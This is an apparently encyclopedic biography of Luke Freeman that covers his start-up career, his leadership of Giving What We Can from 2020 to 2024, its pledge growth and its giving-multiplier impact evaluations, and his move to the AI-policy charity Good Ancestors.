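# Luke Freeman: career in effective giving and AI policy

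## Start-ups and volunteering in Australia, to 2020

Luke Freeman is an Australian who worked in marketing for technology start-ups and volunteered for years in his country's effective altruism groups. In July 2020 he took over Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. He ran it until the start of September 2024, when an interim chief executive took over, and stayed until early October to help with the handover. He then joined Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works mostly on AI safety policy.

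Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In an interview on Submittable's podcast *The Opportunity Motivation*, Freeman called it "first and foremost a question" about how people can do the most good with what they have. Some followers try to do this through their choice of career. People with money to spare can take up effective giving, which means donating to the charities that evidence suggests do the most good per dollar.

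In Giving What We Can's *Luke Freeman with Josh Ross* (2021), Freeman said donors need evidence because charity lacks a price signal. Anyone can see that a $4,000 coffee is a bad buy when the next shop charges $4, but donors never receive what they pay for, so they can fund a very expensive way of helping for years without noticing. He said most people could at best give ten times more than they do, but could easily give 10 to 100 times more effectively. He cited no study for that range. Charity evaluators make these comparisons, and the most important one in Freeman's story is GiveWell, an American organisation that publishes its research on which charities save or improve lives most cheaply.

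The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009. Its main commitment is the 10% Pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income for life to highly effective charities. The pledge is not legally binding. Freeman told Submittable that people keep it because they are more likely to do what they have committed to in advance, especially in public, even when hardly anyone will scroll through the list of names. Members choose their own charities. In Hear This Idea's *Luke Freeman on Giving What We Can and Community Building* (2020), he said the organisation cares that they choose based on strong evidence and reasoning, but leaves their values and appetite for risk to them.

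### School, university and four start-ups

Freeman did his first seven years of schooling at home. After he moved to a regular school, the New South Wales Institute of Sport visited to measure pupils and test their jumping, and he was fast-tracked into rowing. He was soon competing at state and national level, which made it hard to attend early classes and finish the Higher School Certificate, the state's school-leaving qualification. He told Giving What We Can that he looked for another way into university and found he could technically enter as a mature-age student by sitting entrance exams and taking bridging courses. So he left school after grade 10 and started university at 15, paying his way as a freelance web designer and developer.

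Freeman studied media and communications. Giving What We Can's staff profile, *Luke Freeman*, lists degrees and diplomas from Macquarie University in Sydney and Simon Fraser University in Canada. When he took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2023, he wrote that his thesis was on political communication, with a focus on deliberative democracy and voting reform, and that he had once run for parliament. His background is unusual for a senior job in effective altruism, a field with many philosophers, economists and scientists, and he said he had felt out of place among graduates of top universities in Britain and the United States.

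The staff profile lists, without dates, four technology start-ups that Freeman helped to grow: TuShare, Sendle, Coviu and Positly. TuShare ran a website where people gave away things they no longer needed. Sendle, which grew out of TuShare, delivered parcels for small businesses. Coviu makes software for video medical consultations. Freeman worked in marketing at Sendle and says he was "on the initial team". He also describes Sendle as Australia's first technology B Corp, a company certified as meeting social and environmental standards.

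Freeman had more say at Positly, which he co-founded. The company found participants for studies and helped researchers to manage them. Product Hunt's *Luke K. Freeman* records that he was its chief executive by February 2019, when he announced it on that website for new products. Researchers can run psychology experiments cheaply on students at their own university, but then, Freeman told Hear This Idea, "you are going to get a very specific type of person." This biases samples towards people researchers call WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Positly recruited online from a wider pool and screened participants, whereas Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the best-known alternative, tends to give work to whoever comes first.

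By November 2020, a few months after he left the industry, Freeman had become critical of much of it. He told the same interviewers that venture-backed start-ups typically make a few people extremely rich and produce some useful things, but can do a lot of damage along the way. He recalled a marketing conference shortly before the 2016 American presidential election where employees of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica talked about exploiting weaknesses in Facebook. He allowed for plenty of exceptions, and did not give any of this as his reason for changing jobs. He did contrast the industry with Giving What We Can, which he liked because its members were ordinary people who were not waiting for billionaires or governments to act.

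### From GiveWell to the pledge

As a schoolboy, Freeman took part in the 40 Hour Famine, in which young Australians go without food to raise money, and then organised it for his school and church. He was also involved in the Make Poverty History campaign. His family had a middling income and went camping for holidays, and he has said he was shocked to learn how much he had compared with children who lacked basic healthcare through no fault of their own.

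Freeman put off giving money at first. He entered the workforce in 2008, during the financial crisis, on an entry-level wage. He also had credit card debt, because the Australian dollar had fallen just when his Canadian student fees were due. Once he got a raise and the household had a second income, he wanted to start giving, and he told Submittable that he then began to care a good deal about where the money went. He searched the internet for the best charity and began reading. According to Julia Wise and Freeman (2020), *Introducing Luke Freeman as Head of Giving What We Can!*, he found GiveWell in 2011, which led him to effective altruism and Giving What We Can.

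Freeman's first sizeable donation was to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets. He has described hovering over the donate button with his heart racing, wondering whether a good part of his small pay would make any difference, and rereading a report on malaria before he donated. He dates his giving on effective altruist principles to about 2011.

Freeman then donated for five years without taking a pledge. He signed the 10% Pledge in 2016, after watching many others do so, and says he was the 1,560th person to sign. He has also joined Founders Pledge, a similar scheme for entrepreneurs. Sometime before 2020, he spent a month eating on less than $2 a day to raise money for effective charities.

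Freeman's public advice on giving is less austere than that stunt might suggest. He told Submittable that guilt and duty can move people, but that he prefers to present giving as an opportunity. He told Giving What We Can that donors who try to give everything away burn out and stop, and that they should instead choose a meaningful amount they can sustain, then try to beat it. A good marketer might give the same advice, since it removes the most obvious reason for not starting.

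### Volunteering, and a charity that passes money on

Freeman says he became active in the effective altruism community in 2016, the year of his pledge. He took on leadership roles in EA Sydney, the local group, and organised two EAGxAustralia conferences, national gatherings modelled on EA Global, the movement's main conference series. In a job advertisement for an events manager, Effective Altruism Australia described the annual EAGx conference as a place where hundreds of Australians make connections, hear about jobs and sometimes found new projects. Freeman returned as a speaker after changing jobs. In *The future of EA relies on Effective Giving* (Adams and Freeman, 2023), he and his colleague Grace Adams told the conference that the movement was making a mistake if it did not prioritise donations.

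Freeman also donated to this work. In the 2023 question session he said that most of his giving over the previous six years or so had gone to organisations that raise money for other charities or build the community, mainly Effective Altruism Australia and Giving What We Can. He liked to cover costs that "no one else wants to pay for", such as accounting, audits and legal fees. He also guaranteed the EAGxAustralia conferences with his own money so that they would go ahead while he hoped for a grant or another donor.

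Freeman also volunteered outside effective altruism, leading or helping out at Heart for the Homeless, Australian Skeptics and the Sydney chapter of the Global Shapers Community, a World Economic Forum network for people in their twenties. Through Global Shapers he met Josh Ross, co-founder of the charitable ticketing company Humanitix, which later sold tickets for a Peter Singer tour that Giving What We Can sponsored. By June 2023 he also listed volunteering with Good Ancestors, his next employer.

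Effective Altruism Australia was the largest of these commitments. It supports the country's effective altruism groups and, because of tax law, raises money for charities overseas. The Australian Taxation Office's *Gifts and donations* explains that Australians can claim a deduction only for a gift to a "deductible gift recipient", a status that the tax office grants or Parliament writes into law. Foreign charities find that status hard to get. In the early 2020s the Against Malaria Foundation was the only one of GiveWell's top charities to have it.

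Effective Altruism Australia can receive tax-deductible donations and grant the money to partner charities abroad. Donors can name a charity or let Effective Altruism Australia work with GiveWell to decide where the money will do the most good. For someone who pays tax at the top rate of 45%, before levies, a $1,000 gift reduces their tax by $450, so it costs them $550. For a time, Australians could also make these gifts on Giving What We Can's website, with Effective Altruism Australia handling the payment. Giving What We Can's *Tax deductibility of donations* now directs them to give locally instead.

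Freeman said in September 2021 that Effective Altruism Australia had just had its biggest year, moving about $4.2 million. It passed on more than $5 million in the 2021–22 financial year, according to Giving What We Can. In a 2023 submission to the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, the organisation put its grants since 2017 at almost $20 million.

In much of that submission, Effective Altruism Australia complained about legal limits on its work. It is a "public benevolent institution", whose main purpose must be to relieve people in need, and this confines it to global health and poverty. Its leaders had to set up a second charity to raise money for the environment. Other causes that effective altruists care about could not attract tax-deductible donations at all. A defence charity could qualify if it looked after members of the armed forces, veterans or war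 memorials, but not if it tried to prevent a nuclear war. Similarly, an animal charity could qualify for treating injured animals but not for preventing injuries.

In the same submission, the charity wrote that two international evaluators, Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can, had found it highly cost-effective and recommended it. This overstates the independent support, because Giving What We Can does not evaluate individual charities and had based its recommendation on Founders Pledge's research. Founders Pledge never published its full analysis, but it did give the charity grants of US$50,000 and €78,000. The two organisations also shared staff, and Freeman ran one while sitting on the board of the other. Giving What We Can has since dropped the recommendation, because it now relies only on evaluators whose methods it has examined, and it discloses the remaining staff ties on its website.

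It is not clear when Freeman joined that board, became its chair or left. He must have held some senior role by July 2020, when Wise credited him with a history of leadership at the charity. In September 2021 he said he was on the board. That December, the host of a personal finance podcast introduced him as "the Chairperson and a Board Member" in the notes to Aussie Firebug's *51. Luke Freeman* (2021). Yet a career profile on StackForce lists Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, as "Director and Chair" from January 2021. Perhaps Noetel joined as a director that January and became chair later, which would reconcile the two accounts. Noetel now describes himself as chair, so Freeman has at least given up that post.

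### What got him the job

Early in 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism began looking for someone to lead Giving What We Can, which it then ran. Wise had led it since 2017 alongside other work, and she thought it needed more time than she could give. She already knew Freeman. The first meeting she remembered was at an EA Global workshop she led on making local groups more welcoming. Most people had come to listen, but he told the room what EA Sydney did for newcomers. When Wise and Freeman announced his appointment, she cited both his volunteer work leading Effective Altruism Australia and the EAGxAustralia conference, and his record in start-ups and digital marketing.

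Four months into the job, Freeman was applying a rule of thumb from his marketing career to pledges. He told Hear This Idea that people need about seven contacts with a brand before they do what it wants, and that a pledge was no different. He thought of donors as moving down a funnel, which might start with an app that rounds up their spending and lead to a promise of 1% and eventually 10%. Giving What We Can had a calculator on its website that showed visitors where their income placed them in the world. People searched for "how rich am I", clicked on the first result and came across the pledge by accident, which counted as one of the seven or so contacts.

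## Leading Giving What We Can, 2020 to 2024

Freeman took over an organisation that its parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism, had neglected. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, had set up the Centre in 2011 as a legal home for them both, and at first each ran its own affairs. In 2016 the Centre's chief executive took charge of Giving What We Can, and the Centre then invested little in it for three years. Newsletters became rarer, the website lost features, and nobody worked on the pledge full-time. Freeman later described the organisation in this period as "essentially on ice", and said most of its relationships with donors had lapsed or moved elsewhere.

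Wise had been running Giving What We Can alongside her community health work at the Centre. When she announced Freeman's appointment, she wrote that he would also make it more independent again. This took three months. In October 2020, he passed probation and began reporting to the Centre's board instead of its executive director, Max Dalton. *Giving What We Can & EA Funds now operate independently of CEA* (Dalton and Vollmer, 2020) lists underinvestment in Giving What We Can among the Centre's main past mistakes. The Centre still provided operational support, and the two remained one legal entity. Giving What We Can cost $61,000 to run in 2020, with one full-time post from July, and its budget for 2021 was $246,000. Freeman started as its Head, was Executive Director by November 2020 and left as global CEO.

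### The donation platform

For his first year or so, Freeman promoted donations that other people processed. EA Funds, a sister project, ran a donation website and four grantmaking funds. In late 2021 the two projects began to divide this work. EA Funds kept the grants, and Giving What We Can took over the website, which it relaunched under its own name in April 2022 (Giving What We Can, 2022).

A donor on the platform picks a charity or a fund, and Giving What We Can collects the money and passes it on. For some funds, an outside evaluator recommended where the money should go, and Giving What We Can had to check each recipient and make the grant itself. From 2024 it moved these funds to a simpler arrangement, paying each fund's operator directly.

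The platform came with a donor lottery, which had started in 2018. Donors pay into a pot, and one of them is drawn to decide where all of it goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. The winner of a large pot has a reason to spend weeks comparing charities, which someone giving $1,000 has little reason to do. The lotteries had paid out $4.7 million by the time Giving What We Can stopped running them in 2025.

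Running the platform brought new costs, and it never handled most of the giving. In *AMA* (2023), his June question session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freeman said members made over half of the donations he knew of directly to charities or through other websites.

### Evaluating the evaluators

Giving What We Can stopped evaluating charities itself in 2016. Under Freeman, it rebuilt its research team to assess charity evaluators instead. In *Evaluating the evaluators*, Hoeijmakers and Townsend (2022) counted more than 40 organisations and projects in effective giving. Over 25 of them only raised money and had no researchers, so they took their recommendations from others, mainly GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and Founders Pledge. They seemed to choose among these evaluators based on reputation, personal trust or habit. Hoeijmakers and Townsend, then the whole research team, proposed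 to examine the evaluators' methods and promote the recommendations of those that met their standard.

One reader, Hendrik Broering, asked who would evaluate the evaluators of evaluators, and so on forever. Hoeijmakers answered that the same worry applies to the first layer of evaluation, since charities already report on their own impact. He thought another layer was worth having if it added enough information, which a second layer did but a third would not yet do. Donors still have to trust somebody, but they can trust somebody who has compared the options. Freeman took a similar view of small donors. He thought that evaluators would do worse work if no small donors checked anything, but that fewer of them would give if they all had to become experts.

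Giving What We Can published its first five evaluations in November 2023. GiveWell passed, and its calculations stood up to checking, although the team noted how much they depended on subjective judgements, such as how to compare saving a life with improving one. Animal Charity Evaluators did not pass, because its process did too little to measure what an extra dollar would achieve. The team still recommended the corporate campaigns for chickens run by the Humane League, which was on that evaluator's list.

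A commenter named James objected that few experienced animal advocates would choose the Humane League as the single best place for the next dollar, and suspected the team of preferring whatever was easiest to measure. The team conceded "some implicit measurability bias" and said the campaigns were probably much less cost-effective than they had been in 2016 and 2017, but replied that it could not justify any other charity on the list as well as this one. I think James was right on the narrow point that the charity that is easiest to justify isn't necessarily the one that does the most good, though a public recommender has some reason to care about both.

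The other three evaluations covered funds with ties to Giving What We Can, and all three were favourable. Two were of funds run by EA Funds, which belonged to the same parent charity. The third was of the Longtermism Fund, which the philanthropic adviser Longview runs and Giving What We Can had helped to launch and publicise. The reports did criticise these funds, for example for slow replies to applicants, and Giving What We Can declined to recommend EA Funds' global health fund.

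A forum user who signs as Ludwig had already raised the general problem in *Bad omens in current EA governance*. Ludwig first wrote that Giving What We Can did not disclose its conflicts of interest anywhere, then corrected this after one of the organisation's researchers pointed to the page that listed them, but still wanted them displayed more prominently. The research programme continued after Freeman left and completed a third round in 2025.

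### National partners

Donors in other countries, like those in Australia, have a strong tax reason to give through a local organisation. A reader in Brussels pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that in much of the European Union a deduction roughly doubles what a donor can give at the same cost. By mid-2023 Giving What We Can was registered in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, and donors in 11 other countries could get a deduction through local organisations. Freeman wanted to add at least two countries that year.

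Freeman counted Effektiv Spenden in Germany and Doneer Effectief in the Netherlands as close partners, although both recommended much the same charities as Giving What We Can and might have looked like competitors. Effektiv Spenden swapped advice and worked on projects with his team. Ayuda Efectiva looked after Giving What We Can's members in Spain and shared its brand, but kept its own board and made its own grants. Giving What We Can also helped to found and fund a newer group, Don Efficace, which was going to use its platform. Freeman did not think each partner needed to research charities, but he saw a use for local specialists, such as people studying poverty programmes in India. The pitch also had to change between countries, because telling people on a median income how much good they can do works in Germany, he said, but less well in India.

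Freeman's successors ended much of this work. In *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025), they dropped the Canadian branch, the Australian funding partnership, translations and new licences for the brand. They also dropped the educational programmes Giving Games, in which participants decide together how to donate a small sum, and Charity Elections, in which school pupils vote on which charity gets up to $2,000. The leadership said Giving What We Can had spread limited resources across too many projects, and that many of them could still do good if others ran them. Some of the projects predated Freeman's tenure, but he had clearly taken on more than the organisation could staff for long.

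### The case for giving

Freeman did much of the publicity himself. He gave interviews to BBC Radio 4 and the German broadcaster DW News, and hosted the organisation's podcast, which ran for 46 episodes between 2020 and 2023. He wanted other people to speak too, but said hosts sometimes asked for Ord or MacAskill and declined when he suggested someone else.

Freeman aimed to make giving normal. On the podcast Hear This Idea in 2020, he drew on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people differ in how many others must join a movement before they will. One person might pledge after ten friends have, while another might wait until a thousand people have. Each pledge that others can see can therefore prompt the next person to join. Freeman knew that donors worry about looking self-righteous, and he asked listeners to imagine an ancestor who had kept quiet about slavery for fear of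 virtue signalling.

Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2022 strategy and how you can help (and we're hiring!)* (2022) argued that ordinary donations still mattered, partly for their side effects. This was an awkward case to make within effective altruism in early 2022, because a few very rich donors had made the movement feel well funded. In a 2020 survey of the movement, 21% of respondents said Giving What We Can had been important in getting them involved. The strategy also noted that Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's richest supporter, was the 1,906th person to take the pledge, and suggested that promoting good values to such people could be hugely valuable. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

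By June 2023, money was scarcer. Asked where he differed from other leaders, Freeman said he had often disagreed "quite strongly" with how far they had pushed giving aside. At times he saw an extreme aversion to even discussing it. He thought this was a missed opportunity, because giving keeps many people involved and will be the largest contribution some of them make. He also thought donations were steadier than a career spent working directly on a problem, which may come to nothing.

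However, he agreed with much of the opposing case. He accepted that nobody should turn down a high-impact job that suits them because they think an ordinary pledge does more good. He also agreed that the public should not equate effective altruism with giving, or with "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate. He expected most of the money to come from a small number of large donors. And he acknowledged that donations meant to protect the long-term future are riskier and harder to evaluate, so it is harder to advise people on them.

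People still disagree about whether promoting donations draws people away from direct work or towards it. Giving What We Can listed drawing people away from direct work among its own concerns in 2022. As evidence of the opposite effect, Freeman said that a funder had once based a large grant on the organisation's influence on donors' careers. That is suggestive, but it is one funder's judgement. When someone asked for the best reason to think Giving What We Can was bad for the world, Freeman said that its staff might do more good elsewhere and that it might put people off effective giving by promoting it badly.

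He also said most pledges and new donors could be traced to personal advocacy, such as a conversation with a friend. He gave no figures. Dalton and Vollmer had credited some of the growth in 2020 to the podcaster Sam Harris, who discussed the pledge with a large audience. The two accounts are compatible if people need several nudges, as Freeman's marketing rule implied, but then it is hard to say which nudge led someone to pledge or donate. Freeman advised advocates to be warm and to tell people something specific they could do. He said it is demoralising to hear that the world's problems are enormous and need a very unusual person to solve them.

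Freeman thought the movement had become worse at telling memorable stories. An early favourite was PlayPumps, roundabouts that were meant to pump water as children played on them but often worked less well than ordinary hand pumps. Effective altruists had dropped such examples, partly to be more precise and partly because they were bored with them. He wanted to find examples that met the organisation's standards and repeat them until the public absorbed the idea. He accepted that rigour was vital and that simple messages lose nuance. Earning to give, for example, was one of the movement's most repeatable ideas, and he wished people would stop treating it as the whole of effective altruism.

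Another questioner asked about proposals to treat pledgers as the movement's members, who might then elect trustees or allocate some donations. Ludwig had urged Giving What We Can's members to demand control of the organisation, arguing that democratic governance would reduce risk and represent the community's values. Freeman was "very sceptical" of making a pledge a requirement for voting. He warned of unintended consequences but didn't name any. An obvious one is that people might pledge to get a vote. He liked the idea of a voluntary fund whose active members would decide together where the money went.

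This fitted Freeman's earlier argument in *"Big tent" effective altruism is very important (particularly right now)* (2022) that the movement should welcome a broad range of views as MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought it new attention. One critic replied that he was confusing openness to different conclusions with the size of the community.

### Paying for it

At the end of 2020 Giving What We Can had strong reserves and was not raising money for itself. By March 2022 it was looking to raise US$1.45 million. In June 2023 Freeman said it needed roughly £2.4 million by December to fund its current plans through to March 2025.

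Giving What We Can's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a big American grant-maker, which would pay no more than half the budget of an organisation like this one. Freeman also did not want to depend on any single funder for more than half. But small donors were contributing only about $1,200 a month towards running costs, and he was wary of asking them for more, because an organisation that advises people where to give looks less trustworthy if it keeps recommending itself. He was considering letting donors add something for running costs when they gave to a charity.

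Other funders had reasons to hesitate. Giving What We Can raised money for several causes, so a funder who cared about only one of them might discount much of what it achieved. Some assumed that such an old organisation already had plenty of money. Freeman said that some were also anxious about the parent charity after FTX collapsed. He had also turned down funding to avoid conflicts of interest. The shortage of money kept him from hiring more researchers and fundraisers, or a manager for Britain.

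### Leaving Effective Ventures

In September 2022, Giving What We Can told donors that its parent, the legal entity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, was changing its name to the Effective Ventures Foundation (*Announcement*, 2022). The Centre continued as one project within the foundation. Ludwig thought this structure exposed every project to the others' legal troubles and wanted Effective Ventures to break up.

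In December 2023 Giving What We Can announced that it would leave Effective Ventures. It wanted a structure and board that suited its mission, more control over its costs, more openness about how it worked, and the ability to manage its own legal and reputational risks. The announcement did not mention FTX, but Freeman's remarks about nervous funders six months earlier suggest one such risk. Giving What We Can had considered independence for some time, but the choice was not entirely its own. In *EV updates*, published the same month, Effective Ventures said it was offboarding all its projects.

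Giving What We Can had already registered an American charity, Giving What We Can USA Inc., and had begun registering others in Britain and Canada. It had to recruit new boards, transfer its brand, contracts and data, and move the donation platform and every programme on it to the new charities. It expected most of this to take a year.

Giving What We Can (2024) announced on 31 August that the separation was complete, with independent charities in the United States and Britain. It said it could already process gifts of shares and cryptocurrency faster than before. Its Canadian charity was waiting for charitable status, and still had not received it when Freeman's successors abandoned the branch in April 2025. 80,000 Hours (2025), which had also announced its departure in December 2023, did not report completing its own separation until May 2025.

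## How much Giving What We Can grew, and what it achieved per dollar

When Freeman announced in September 2024 that he was leaving, he wrote that Giving What We Can had roughly doubled the number of 10% Pledges in his four years, which is about right. The published count closest to his start is in *5,000 people have pledged* (2020), where the organisation celebrated passing that number on 27 September. The totals below add up the pledges in its database by the year they began, except for 2023 and 2024, which come from its later evaluation.

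| End of year | 10% Pledges (approximate) | New pledges that year (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4,500 | 530 |
| 2020 | 5,500 | 1,040 |
| 2021 | 6,700 | 1,220 |
| 2022 | 8,200 | 1,480 |
| 2023 | 8,800 | 600 |
| 2024 | 9,600 | 900 |

Giving What We Can had about 4,800 pledges when Freeman took over, assuming pledges came in evenly through the first nine months of 2020. By October 2024 it probably had between 9,000 and 9,500, a little under twice as many.

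Freeman left Giving What We Can with a target of 10,000 pledgers by the end of 2024, which it missed by about 400. In November 2024, it told supporters that it was nearing 10,000 and would hold a Pledge Week in December. It reached 10,000 in August 2025, as it announced in *A big milestone* (2025), and had 11,028 by mid-2026.

Donations grew too. Members had given at least $195 million by September 2020, and the University of Oxford (2022) put the total at more than $250 million in March 2022. Donors recorded $80 million in donations for 2024 alone, according to Giving What We Can's *What we achieved together* (2025). But many of these donors would have donated anyway, and running Giving What We Can costs money that could have gone to charity.

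### The giving multiplier

Giving What We Can estimates its impact per dollar with a giving multiplier, the number of dollars it causes to go to highly effective charities for each dollar it spends. In 2025 it spent $2.3 million and caused an estimated $16 million in donations, a multiplier of about 7. According to its *Understanding and improving our impact is core to our work*, if the multiplier were below 1x, its funders could do more good by giving directly to the charities.

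In *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (2025), Aidan Whitfield, a researcher at the organisation, estimated how much effective giving it had caused. Whitfield started with the $66.7 million that pledgers had recorded for those two years, excluding a few very large donors. Surveys suggested that pledgers gave about 14% more than they recorded, which raises the total to $76 million. About 77% of that, or $59 million, went to charities or funds that met the organisation's standard for effectiveness. Whitfield then estimated from surveys that Giving What We Can had caused 33% of this giving. Without the organisation, that $19 million would not have been donated, or would have gone to less effective charities.

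This counts money when people donate it. A second method counts it when they pledge, which means forecasting decades of giving. Whitfield fitted a curve to the share of pledgers who record any donation *t* years after pledging:

share = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*

The curve starts at 59%, drops to 44% after one year and 29% after five, then roughly levels off. Pledgers who record donations give an average of about $8,500 a year. Over a 35-year pledge, allowing for unrecorded giving, that comes to about $100,000 per pledger. Whitfield then discounted future donations by 3.5% a year, because charities can do more with money they get sooner, and this cut the figure to $61,000. After the same adjustments for effectiveness and influence, each new pledge was worth about $15,000.

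Multiplying this by the 1,347 pledges gained in 2023 and 2024, and adding a little for temporary Trial Pledges, gives $22 million. Adding that to the $19 million from the first method would count some giving twice, once when it was pledged and again when it was donated. Whitfield averaged the two figures instead, getting about $20 million.

Another $7 million came from people who donated through the website without a pledge. Whitfield then subtracted $3.9 million for the good that staff might have done elsewhere, on the rough assumption that they could have earned twice as much and donated half of it. That left $23.5 million. Running costs were also $3.9 million, so the multiplier was 6x.

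The estimate depends heavily on what donors say they would have done without Giving What We Can. Nobody can check that, and donors who like the organisation may overstate its influence. Many donors also don't answer the surveys. Whitfield assumed that Giving What We Can had influenced them half as much as those who answered, but admitted having no strong reason for choosing half. When a reader worried on the Effective Altruism Forum that the organisation took too much credit, Whitfield replied that it claimed credit only for the share of pledge donations that its surveys suggested it had caused.

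Some pledgers record no donations. They don't have to report their giving, so they may still be keeping the promise, but a small follow-up survey found little sign that most of them were donating. The pledge count is therefore a poor guide to how many people are giving 10%.

### From 30x to 6x

Giving What We Can has published three of these evaluations. For the first two, it also calculated a conservative multiplier, choosing at every step the figure a reasonable sceptic might pick.

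| Period | Value caused | Running costs | Multiplier | Conservative multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | $62 million | $2.1 million | 30x | 9x |
| 2023–2024 | $24 million | $3.9 million | 6x | 0.9x |
| 2025 | $16 million | $2.3 million | 7x | |

Much of the high multiplier in Giving What We Can's *2020–2022 impact evaluation* (2023) came from a forecast. Pledgers donated $26 million because of the organisation in those three years, and new pledgers were expected to bring in $83 million over their lifetimes. The evaluation gave the forecast a weight of one third. The multiplier would have been about 20x if it had counted only money already donated.

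The fall from 30x to 6x has two main real-world causes. New pledges fell roughly 40%, from about 1,200 a year to 700, and annual costs grew about 2.5-fold, from $760,000 to $2 million. Together, these changes would reduce 30x to about 7x (30 × 0.6 ÷ 2.5), close to the published figure.

That calculation is slightly too simple, because fewer new pledges do not reduce what existing pledgers give, and donations from people without a pledge held steady at almost $22 million a year. Changes in method account for some of the fall. In the first evaluation, the average pledger's recorded giving was assumed to stay level for decades. With more data, Whitfield found that it declined as people stopped recording donations, which was the main reason the estimated value of a pledge dropped from $24,000 to $15,000. Whitfield also excluded far more of the largest donors without a pledge, which roughly halved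 the value credited to non-pledge donors.

Whitfield thought some of these changes should also apply to the earlier period, with a "small but noticeable" effect on its multiplier. Applying both to the old calculation lowers the multiplier from 30x to roughly 20x, a larger effect than Whitfield suggested. That still leaves a large fall, mostly due to higher spending. Whitfield calculated that the 2023–2024 multiplier would have been about 17x if annual costs had stayed the same.

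Some of the extra spending went on leaving Effective Ventures, and some on a larger team. It had little visible return within those two years. The donations that pledgers made each year because of Giving What We Can rose only from $9.3 million to $9.6 million. The organisation had warned in March 2023 that its multiplier would probably fall that year, because it was building for long-term growth. A lower multiplier can be justified if the organisation moves more money in total, but the estimated total also fell in 2023 and 2024, from about $21 million a year to $12 million, partly because of the new methods.

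The conservative estimate also fell, from 9x to 0.9x, just below the break-even point of 1x. Whitfield considered a return that low very unlikely, because every pessimistic assumption would have to be right at once, but no longer claimed that the return was high under all reasonable assumptions.

Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* had slightly better results, reporting 24% growth in new 10% Pledges. It also found that pledgers were dropping out faster than Whitfield had estimated, but that those who stayed gave more over time.

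### Two outside estimates

Giving What We Can did all three evaluations itself, and Freeman helped with the database and survey design for the first. The main outside check is *GWWC’s Giving Multiplier*, by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which compares causes and advises donors. CEARCH relied on Giving What We Can for data, but declined to let the organisation evaluate CEARCH in 2024, to avoid a conflict of interest.

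CEARCH estimated Giving What We Can's multiplier for 2025 at 13x. It had first published 14x, then found a mistake in its adjustment for the ten largest donors, and a reader later pointed out that its updated spreadsheet gave 10x. The estimate ranged from 0x with every important input at its lowest plausible value to 100x with every one at its highest.

CEARCH's 13x is not directly comparable with the organisation's 7x for the same year, because CEARCH estimated what an additional dollar would achieve, whereas Giving What We Can estimated what the average dollar had achieved. An additional dollar should normally do less, because an organisation funds its most useful work first. CEARCH assumed that the first tenth of the budget produces ten units of benefit, the next tenth nine, and so on down to one. The last 30% of the budget then produces six of the 55 units, or 11% of the benefit. Giving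 What We Can's own guess for that share was 10%.

Other choices CEARCH made raised its estimate. It supplemented the surveys with outside evidence on how people give, and tried to include effects that Giving What We Can left out, such as donations after retirement and people moving into useful careers.

CEARCH was "definitely more pessimistic" about how pledgers' giving changes over time. The first evaluation had found that average recorded giving rose the longer pledgers had been members, because increases from those who stayed more than made up for those who dropped out. CEARCH suspected this was partly because early members, who joined a tiny movement in 2010, may have been unusually committed. When it compared pledgers within the same intake, giving rose by only $35 a year, which was indistinguishable from no change, so it treated giving as almost flat.

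CEARCH was right to doubt the rise, and Whitfield's later data suggest that even a flat trend was too optimistic. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who had led Giving What We Can's research, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum and did not dispute the result. He thanked CEARCH for its "good, challenging questions" and hoped for more outside evaluations of groups like his.

Another reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't give more if the multiplier was so high. James Snowden of Open Philanthropy said it still capped its share of the budget, by then at about 70%, and expected to reduce this.

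Vasco Grilo, who often checks this kind of estimate, reworked the 2023–2024 figures in *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*. He counted only the forecast value of new pledges and used three models of how giving changes over time. His multipliers were between 8x and 9x, somewhat higher than the organisation's own 6x. The outside estimates therefore don't suggest that Giving What We Can overstated its impact in its later evaluations, though they use much of the same data.

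### A few large donors

In the first evaluation, less than 1% of donors, a few dozen people, gave half of all recorded donations. Several hundred more gave the next 40%. One could object that although Giving What We Can talks so much about people on ordinary incomes, it could perhaps look after its richest members and neglect the rest.

Freeman got a version of this question in his 2023 Q&A. He accepted the figures and said he would like more large donors, but called the other half of the money "no less crucial". He argued that every pledge also helps make effective giving normal. He expected such indirect effects to be much larger than the measurable donations if the organisation came close to achieving its mission. That may be true, but it is hard to test. He said the next evaluation would begin to measure some of these effects, but it did not.

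In the surveys, the largest donors were the least influenced by Giving What We Can. In 2023–2024, Whitfield found no evidence that the organisation had affected the four pledgers who averaged more than $1 million a year, and left them out. After adjusting for non-response, the other major pledgers attributed about 14% of their giving to Giving What We Can, compared with 37% for everyone else. Among donations made outside the pledge, Whitfield excluded those from anyone who gave more than $140,000 in a year, which removed $20 million, or 45% of the total. The donations that Giving What We Can caused are therefore probably spread more evenly across donors than the donations it recorded.

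CEARCH still recommended hiring staff to work with rich donors, because even a small influence on a huge donation can be worth a lot. By 2025, several pledgers giving $1 million or more said Giving What We Can did affect how much they gave. Freeman saw a gap in support for people giving between about $50,000 and $1 million a year, and thought the organisation might introduce them to advisers and groups of similar donors.

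### How much was Freeman's doing

The evaluations include periods when Freeman was not in charge. The first begins six months before he arrived, and the second runs for three months after he left. Hoeijmakers led the organisation for part of 2024, first while Freeman was on leave and then as interim chief executive.

The timing of the early growth is the best evidence in Freeman's favour. Giving What We Can had gone years without a full-time leader before he took over, and new pledges had fallen every year, from 974 in 2016 to 526 in 2019. They nearly doubled in 2020, and about half of that year's pledges came after late September, when he had been in the job for less than three months. They kept rising in 2021 and 2022.

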